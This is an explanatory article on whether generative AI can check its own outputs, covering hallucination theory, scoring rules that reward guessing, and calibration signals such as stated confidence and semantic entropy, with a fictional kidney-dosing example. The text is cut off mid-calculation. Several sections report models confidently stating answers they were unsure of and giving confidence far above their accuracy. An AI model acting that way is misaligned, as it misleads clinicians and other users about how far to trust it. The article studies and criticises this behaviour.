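# Can generative AI verify what it outputs? Truth, checking and run-to-run variation in safety-critical use

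## What would it mean for a generative AI system to verify its output?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Most research on whether these systems can check their own output concerns large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Doctors, lawyers and engineers now use language models at work, where a false answer can do much more harm than in casual conversation.

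Suppose a doctor asks a hospital assistant built on a language model what dose of a certain antibiotic to give a patient with failing kidneys. Most adults take 500 mg, but failing kidneys clear the drug slowly, so this patient should get 250 mg. The drug and its doses are fictional, but *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a series of cases in which language models gave inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations for patients with kidney impairment.

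### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up "echidna". A token in Claude models averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

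A model's vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the model computes the probability that each one comes next, given all the tokens so far. During training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in the text get slightly higher probabilities. Further training, known as post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but still writes one token at a time.

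A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and software then picks one. Suppose that after the words "The recommended dose is", the hospital's model gives 500 mg a probability of 0.45, 250 mg 0.30, 750 mg 0.15 and 1,000 mg 0.10, treating each dose as a single token. The software picks at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the probabilities. The dart hits 500 mg most often and 250 mg in three throws out of ten. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. Because the pick is random, two doctors who type the same question can get different doses, which is an example of run-to-run variation.

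Temperature is a setting that resizes the pieces before the throw. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the four doses it gives these values, rounded:

| Dose | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 250 mg (correct) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 750 mg | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
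| 1,000 mg | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A lower temperature makes the assistant's answers more consistent, which in this case means it gives the wrong dose more often. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable option, and every doctor is told 500 mg. No temperature can make the correct dose the most probable, because changing the temperature never changes the order of the probabilities. Hospitals also can't always choose the temperature. Aboulalaâ notes that several leading models reject changed values, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests that set the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

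### Likely text and true statements

The 0.45 probability the model assigns to 500 mg is a forecast about text. If most writing about the antibiotic concerns patients with healthy kidneys, 500 mg may well be the more common continuation, and the forecast is good even though the dose is wrong. Aboulalaâ explains this through calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Training pushes a model toward calibration about which token comes next, so a model can predict token frequencies exactly and still give a high probability to a false sentence. The result is plausible output, meaning text that resembles what a knowledgeable source would say, whether or not it is true.

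Sentence probabilities also depend on things that have no bearing on truth, such as length and the wording of the prompt. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so seven tokens at 0.45 each come to about 0.004, and a long, correct explanation of the kidney dose will usually have a far lower probability than "500 mg" alone. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model assessing a patient. Under one prompt it gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15; under a reworded prompt with the same facts, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for the urgent meaning is 0.60 both times. Estimating the probability that the patient needs urgent care requires comparing such totals with an independent standard over many cases, and in Dixon's illustration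 this corrects the 0.60 to 0.51. The "70%" that a model prints when asked for its confidence is another quantity again, and may partly reflect a habit of rounding.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) shows that a language model performs the same basic operation whether it outputs fact or fiction. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it produces "Neil Armstrong". Given a line about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, it produces "the Shire". To a reader, the first answer concerns the physical world and the second a novel, but the model produces both by continuing the text in a likely way.

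What is likely is often also true. Williamson gives the example of a page from a geometry proof with one symbol hidden. A casual reader can guess that the symbol names a point, but someone who follows the mathematics can be nearly certain which point. Williamson argues that predicting that token well takes some sort of understanding, which the picture of the model as a "stochastic parrot" leaves out. Similarly, a model would better predict case notes written by careful kidney specialists if it picked up the relation between kidney function and dose. Models still hallucinate, meaning they produce confident and plausible outputs that are false or unsupported by the source they supposedly report, for reasons that are partly statistical.

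### What counts as a check

Verification is any procedure that separates correct outputs from incorrect ones better than chance, and a verifier is whatever carries it out. In symbols, a verifier must satisfy

P(pass | correct) > P(pass | incorrect).

Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. If a coin toss decides whether each answer passes, about 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones get through, so a fifth of the passed answers are wrong, the same share as before. A verifier that passes 72 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones (false acceptances) does better, since only about 6% of the answers it passes are wrong. It also rejects 8 correct answers, which matters if a doctor is waiting. A procedure can do better than a coin toss and still be far too weak for a hospital.

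Shanahan lists the ways in which people find out whether a statement is true: they look for themselves, consult a reference work, ask someone who knows, think it through or argue it out with others. For the dose, a check could come from any of these places:

- a signal inside the model, such as how widely it spreads its probability over the doses
- a second pass, in which the same model receives its answer back with an instruction to look for mistakes
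- another model, which answers the question afresh or reviews the answer
- an outside tool or record, such as a dosing calculator, the hospital's drug formulary or the patient's blood tests
- a person, most likely the pharmacist

The value of a check depends largely on whether it adds new information. A signal inside the model and a second pass by that model both rest on the training that produced the answer, so if that training led the model to neglect the patient's kidney function, it may do so again. Another model may have learned from much of the same text. A blood test supplies a fact about this patient that no training text contains. But checking an outside record settles only the question that was looked up. A formulary lookup that confirms 500 mg as a standard adult dose will pass that dose even though it is wrong for this patient.

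Hospitals can also combine a model's checks with a pharmacist's. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a test on 91 prescribing errors set in 40 clinical vignettes, comparing pharmacists alone, a model with access to retrieved documents, and the two together. The combination was the most accurate, at 61%, but still missed about two errors in five. On errors that could cause serious harm, it was one and a half times as accurate as the pharmacist alone.

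### "No means to verify"

The computer scientist Peter Denning is much more skeptical in the *Communications of the ACM* column *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, writing that language models "have no means to verify" that what they state is true. Users have to check the output against other information, and the web is a poor source because models have already absorbed its errors in training and search engines now put model-written summaries above their results. Denning adds that early experiments sometimes reduced the hallucination rate to about 15%, which is too high for critical applications. That figure is weak evidence about current models, and it doesn't measure whether anything can identify the wrong answers.

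Denning's sentence can be read to mean that a language model has no built-in truth check. This is true of the basic design. Aboulalaâ observes that nothing in the next-token training objective refers to the world, and Shanahan points out that the model on its own has no external reality against which to measure its words. But products usually include more than the model. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan disowns the view that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors and distinguishes the bare model from larger systems that retrieve web pages, run code or take input from a camera. For example, a hospital assistant that looks up a patient's kidney function before answering can check its answer against that record, which the bare model cannot do.

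The sentence could also mean that the model offers no usable signal of correctness. This is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from the absence of a built-in truth check. Shanahan came close to inferring it in 2022, when he wrote that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. But a signal can correlate with truth even if the model has no access to the truth. If a model tends to spread its probability over many doses when its training text was thin or contradictory, then a wide spread is a warning of error, and a program that acts on that warning is a verifier.

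Experiments are needed to show whether models carry such signals. Dixon found one in a fairly narrow setting, using financial text and simulated cases whose true probabilities were known. Dixon grouped the model's phrases by meaning and calibrated the totals. The resulting estimates were better than the confidence figures the same model printed, and in the simulations they came close to the true probabilities on new cases. The order of the evidence in the prompt still affected the results. Dixon advises using the estimate only where it has passed its tests, and otherwise having the system decline to answer, gathering more evidence or turning to human review.

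A third possibility is that Denning means only that nothing guarantees a true answer. Parts of the column support this reading. Denning doubts that anyone will find restrictions on prompts that rule out hallucinations, and says that researchers have been unable to define a "safe operating range" for language models. Chip makers, by comparison, test how errors increase with clock speed and warn customers not to run the chip too fast. It seems hard to dispute that language models offer no guarantee of a true answer to open-ended questions. But a system without that guarantee could still have a check that catches nine errors out of ten. Much of the sentence's force comes from treating these claims as one, so that evidence for a missing truth check or a missing guarantee appears to show that there is no signal either.

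### Trust without a guarantee

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Pritchard (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Denning's while granting that these systems are mostly accurate. Pritchard considers two kinds of trust. One is trust in a person who tells us something, which requires at least that the person believes it. On Pritchard's account, generative AI has no beliefs, so it can no more be trusted in this way than a thermometer can.

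Trust in an object, such as a parachute, requires no beliefs, but it does require what Pritchard calls safety, meaning that the object could not easily have failed. A high success rate is not enough. A parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but very nearly jams every time is not safe in this sense. Similarly, someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right but does not know it. They would know it if they had read the result in a respected newspaper. Pritchard compares generative AI to the unsafe parachute. It gives accurate answers by default, but accuracy does not govern its output, so it could easily have given a false answer instead.

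No improvement in error detection would answer the argument about persons, which depends on belief and understanding, but Pritchard's own parachute example suggests a reply to the argument about objects. A skydiver's reserve parachute does not make the main one more reliable, but the two together cannot easily fail, because the failure of the main parachute triggers the reserve. An AI assistant in a hospital might earn the same kind of trust if something dependably caught its wrong doses and sent them to a pharmacist. Catching them is harder than noticing that a parachute has not opened, because a wrong dose of 500 mg looks like any other dose. Pritchard leaves room for this kind of reply, accepting that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check its output against independent support.

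### When an error can injure someone

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly or indirectly injure or kill people. Aircraft controls, infusion pumps and weapons are obvious examples, and the engineer Missy Cummings argues against using generative AI in weapons. Software that only gives advice can also be safety-critical, because it can cause harm indirectly. If a nurse gives the dose that the hospital assistant recommends, an error in that dose can do as much damage as a faulty pump.

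In a system like this, an error tends to be much less dangerous if somebody notices it. If the assistant returns a garbled line, or 50,000 mg, or nothing at all, the doctor opens the formulary and the patient waits a few minutes. Engineers can plan for that kind of failure, and Denning counts it as part of a machine's competence that it "degrades gracefully" when something goes wrong. But a wrong answer of 500 mg looks normal, so the doctor doesn't open the formulary. The order goes to the pharmacy, and the first sign of trouble may be the patient's condition. Training on likely text makes this worse in one respect, because it makes absurd doses that anyone would spot rarer but leaves the wrong doses that look normal.

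The share of answers that are wrong and pass the check equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two assistants that recommend drug doses. The first is wrong 5% of the time and its check catches nine in ten errors, so 5 wrong doses get through in every 1,000 answers. The second is wrong only 2% of the time, but its errors look so ordinary that its check misses four in five, so 16 get through. If the hospital compared only accuracy, it would choose the second.

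## Why do these systems produce false statements that sound right?

Errors are hardest to catch when they look like any other answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three gave a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund that supposedly trades in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

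*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature*, traces plausible false statements to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, creates statistical pressure toward error even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later, benchmarks that count only correct answers reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

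### From writing to judging

The mathematical part starts from the task of labeling texts as valid or as errors, which looks easier than writing them. The plausible texts a model might produce are divided into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Half the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to do the labeling: a text is labeled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise.

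Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false. If the last two terms are small, a model that mislabels 10% of the test items must produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

The factor of two comes from how the test mixes its items. If the rule passes an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The factor also applies when the rule rejects valid texts. Suppose these texts make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability on texts below the cut-off. The valid texts among them can hold very little of that probability, since each has at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it falls on errors.

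The term δ measures a weak kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because while it exists, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would improve the model's predictions. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

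The bound can be tight, as in the example of a stranger's birthday. If the date never appears in the training text, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the true one. It mislabels all the valid items and none of the errors, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997. A model that picks a date at random has an error rate of 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

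The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains plenty, which should make matters worse.

A model sometimes fails the labelling test because its design suits the task badly. Language models process tokens instead of letters, for instance, and can miscount the letters in a word. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. They could not use "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so they were wrong at least half the time on that pair of sentences. Better designs fixed that error, but they can't fix errors about facts that follow no pattern.

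### Facts that appear only once

A model cannot work out a person's birthday from text about other people, so its error rate on birthdays depends on how often questions concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, that estimates this kind of quantity by counting the items that appear exactly once in a sample.

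Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. If one mention were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the other 999 did not include that person's birthday. The next birthday question is much like the removed mention, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday is not in the training text. If the model names a date anyway, the date will almost certainly be wrong. A base model, which has had only pretraining, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

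The model may well have memorized the 200 dates that appeared once. It mainly makes errors about people who never appeared, and the single mentions only help us estimate how many such people there are.

The exact bound has some corrections. Let s be the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, N the number of examples, and m the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

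error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, m is 364. With s = 0.20, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the bound is about 0.18. The 1,000 mentions above would be far too few for the bound to guarantee anything. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about s, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can reach.

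This result needs stronger assumptions than the general one. It assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each has only one wording, and that people ask about each fact roughly as often as the training text mentions it. The bound is uninformative for facts that appear many times, such as countries' capitals, which models rarely get wrong. The account fits invented book and article references less well, because they have been a prominent kind of hallucination even though most publications are mentioned several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor design causes these errors, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

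The right antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys is probably easier for a model to produce than a person's birthday and harder than a country's capital. The model can partly work out the dose from how the body clears similar drugs, but the exact figure for a rarely used drug may appear in only one or two documents.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to answer "I don't know". Developers have had some success with this, and Kalai and colleagues blame its limits on how the field scores models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by answering and none by abstaining. Under this grading, even a slim chance of being right makes answering the better choice.

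In a review of ten influential benchmarks, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under its instructions, graders could score a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6 out of 10) above an unhelpful but honest one (3 or 4).

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (2025) got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

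It is harder to say how much this has shaped the models people use. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data, designs and training methods with these scores in mind. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Exams for people have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues pick a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. A model that is right with probability c then expects to score

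c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points. Answering at 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 on average, so the model should abstain. At 95% the average is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, and it should answer.

| Threshold t | Deduction | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
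| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The less familiar part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A good model would then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when an error loses 9 points. They want developers to add these rubrics to the existing main benchmarks, because one more specialized hallucination test would do little to offset all the tests that reward guessing.

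A February 2026 test on SimpleQA applied a simple remedy for hallucination to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The remedy lowered all four models' scores under ordinary grading. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when grading deducted a point for each wrong answer, but its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

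With an open rubric, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty tested. The gain at a penalty of zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the remedy for that case so that the model submitted the better of its two answers.

Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A hospital that tells its assistant to answer only when it is 90% sure should not assume that the assistant can follow the instruction. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that most users give no such instruction.

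### Is hallucination inevitable?

Under the pretraining bound, a model cannot both imitate its training text closely and avoid errors about facts it could not have learned. This does not prove that every language model must hallucinate. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and it is consistent with the theorem because its output is so unlike the training text that δ becomes large and the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

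A different argument comes from the theory of computation. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

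The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Turing on the limits of logic and computation. In its simplest version, a system A examines computer programs and reports whether they always finish running. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A reports that G finishes, G goes into an endless loop. Otherwise, G stops at once. A safe system cannot report that G finishes, because G would then loop forever and the report would be false. So A does not report it, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and be sure that G finishes, but A can never give that answer. A human can therefore provably solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI.

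Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that behave randomly, and to planning and finding paths through networks. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers. These results depend on very strict definitions, under which a system is unsafe if it makes one false claim and is not an AGI if it fails one contrived puzzle about its own behavior. They note that looser versions of the three properties could be compatible and still useful. A question about a kidney dose does not refer to the system that answers it, so the proof does not rule out a system that gets every dose right.

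The theorem also allows for a system that never says anything false, as long as it sometimes declines to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan mention a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is unavoidable in a certain formal model. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", which seems right for systems that may decline to answer. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

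This reply is correct, but it guarantees little. A hospital assistant that answered every question with "ask the pharmacist" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A useful model has to abstain mostly on the questions it would get wrong, and how well current models do this has to be measured.

### How often current models are wrong

The firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, argues, as Kalai and colleagues do, that most benchmarks reward guessing. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This amounts to the Kalai rule with t = 0.5.

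On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leader is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong and that it leaves the remaining 9% or so unanswered or only partly answered. Those figures support three quite different error rates:

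| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2, approximate rate |
|---|---|
| all questions | 12% |
| all questions answered either correctly or wrongly | 13% |
| all questions not answered correctly | 57% |

Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for the share in the last row, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. For Fable 5.2, that is more than half the time. Kalai and colleagues use the same phrase for wrong answers as a share of all questions. A reader who compares one kind of rate with the other could be off by a factor of nearly five.

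Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. This means at most about 4% of all its answers can be wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But its net score is no higher than 64, the third-best on the leaderboard, so it must have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly and left roughly a third or more without a full answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm an unanswered question does. If a doctor can look the dose up in a minute, Gemini is safer.

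A model with very little factual knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

Models have improved a lot on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving barely more correct answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 on the original questions, which means it got about 24% wrong. Fable 5.2 got about 12% wrong on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. That is still a lot of wrong answers, even considering that these questions are harder than most of what people ask.

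The laboratories' own figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gives a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not state what these are percentages of. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's figure changed to 2% within hours of the launch and later went back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is large relative to a rate of about 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of test items.

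OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures the share of Astra's responses that contain any factual error. One false detail in a long response is enough, so this rate can be high even if most statements are true. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error that the user had reported. OpenAI warns that the rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the test includes only conversations in which a user had already reported an error.

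Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, so it looks better on accuracy alone, but its net score is slightly lower. In tests of another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

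## Does a model carry any signal of whether its answer is right?

Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 sometimes states an answer confidently while unsure of it implies that signs of doubt can exist without reaching the reader. Researchers have looked for such signs in four places:

| Signal | Access needed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities: how probable the model made its own words | The probabilities, which providers do not always supply | Doubt about facts gets mixed up with choice of wording |
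| Stated confidence: the figure the model gives when asked | Text only | The figure is often too high |
| Spread of meanings: how far repeated answers disagree | Text only, but several answers per question | It misses an error that the model repeats every time |
| Linear probe: a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally | The model's internals, plus questions with known answers | It can weaken on subjects outside its training |

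Calibration is one way to judge these signals. Another is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one give 1.

A signal can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If the hospital assistant reports 80% confidence in every dose and gets 80% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong doses get the same score. If it reports 99% for every right dose and 98% for every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but a doctor who takes the 98% at face value will be badly misled.

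### Early evidence

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2, three strong models of the time, gave their answers to questions matched their accuracy. It found that they did not, calling the answer "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the options had letters and the model saw them all before choosing. In this format the whole answer is a single letter, so its probability does not depend on wording. But replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration.

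For open-ended questions, researchers had a model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". This score, P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones, although models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. The score worked better when the model was first shown several of its other answers. Good calibration depended on including solved examples in the prompt.

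Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The prediction was a score called P(IK), for "I know". A predictor trained only on trivia also helped identify which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions the model would get right. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks, so a score of 0.7 on a coding question did not mean a 70% chance of success. The score rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document.

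### What post-training does to calibration

Most of those experiments used base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why a base model should be calibrated. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning and take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

When this share doesn't match the model's accuracy, a simple adjustment of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining tends to remove the mismatch. It tends to close the gap δ in Kalai and colleagues' bound for the same reason. Removing the mismatch, however, requires the model to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. Otherwise it cannot identify which questions need the adjustment.

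Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in this argument, but their experiments fit it well. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not, which makes sense if the model only works out its answer as it reasons. Models with instruction training were not reliably calibrated in any answer style. That training rewards something other than predicting text, so it need not remove the mismatch.

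*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. The chat version was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model toward answers people prefer. Its answers changed more than the base version's when the researchers reworded a question. Earlier work had found that this kind of training can "collapse" a model's range of answers to a few.

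The miscalibration caused by training on human feedback is at least partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This suggests that the training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left much of the information in them intact. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead proposes correcting the problem during training, by rewarding the model for correct answers and for repeated answers that agree more when they are correct.

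### Stated confidence in recent models

Most users see only the text, so the confidence a model states is often the only signal they have. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested stated confidence on questions with clean evidence and questions with buried evidence. With clean evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right, so it made more than ten times as many errors as its stated confidence implied.

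The figures were also of little use for ranking answers, because 118 of Sol's 123 scored answers with buried evidence fell in that same top band. The five answers with lower confidence were mostly wrong, but they accounted for only a few of the errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

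Researchers often summarize such results as an expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in band) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration benchmark, warns that the result is sensitive to the number of confidence bands. The formula also leaves out the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model can score the same as an overconfident one.

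*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports this error for models filling gaps in mathematical proofs. The average error was 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.27 for Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 was second-best at the task. The first three models differed more in the top confidence band, which matters more for safety. Their errors there were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, so GPT-5.2 was very likely right when it was most confident.

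GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, had a top-band gap of about 0.16 on the evidence questions, about twenty times the earlier model's. Both the model and the task changed, so we can't tell from these two tests which caused the difference. A hospital could not assume that good calibration on one task would carry over to the next model or another kind of question.

A model's confidence can be informative even when it is a poor guide to the actual success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give each a probability of success. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the model had given the settled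 one the higher probability about 71% of the time (AUROC 0.714). Ranking these conjectures was hard because the model had already left out every problem it thought unpromising.

### Semantic entropy

A model can also reveal doubt by giving different answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. Their method has four steps:

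1. The software puts the question to the model ten times at temperature 1.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If it has no access to the probabilities, it uses each group's share of the ten answers, which works about as well.
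4. It computes the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of spread: entropy = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each group.

Suppose the hospital assistant answers 500 mg six times, 250 mg three times and 750 mg once. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

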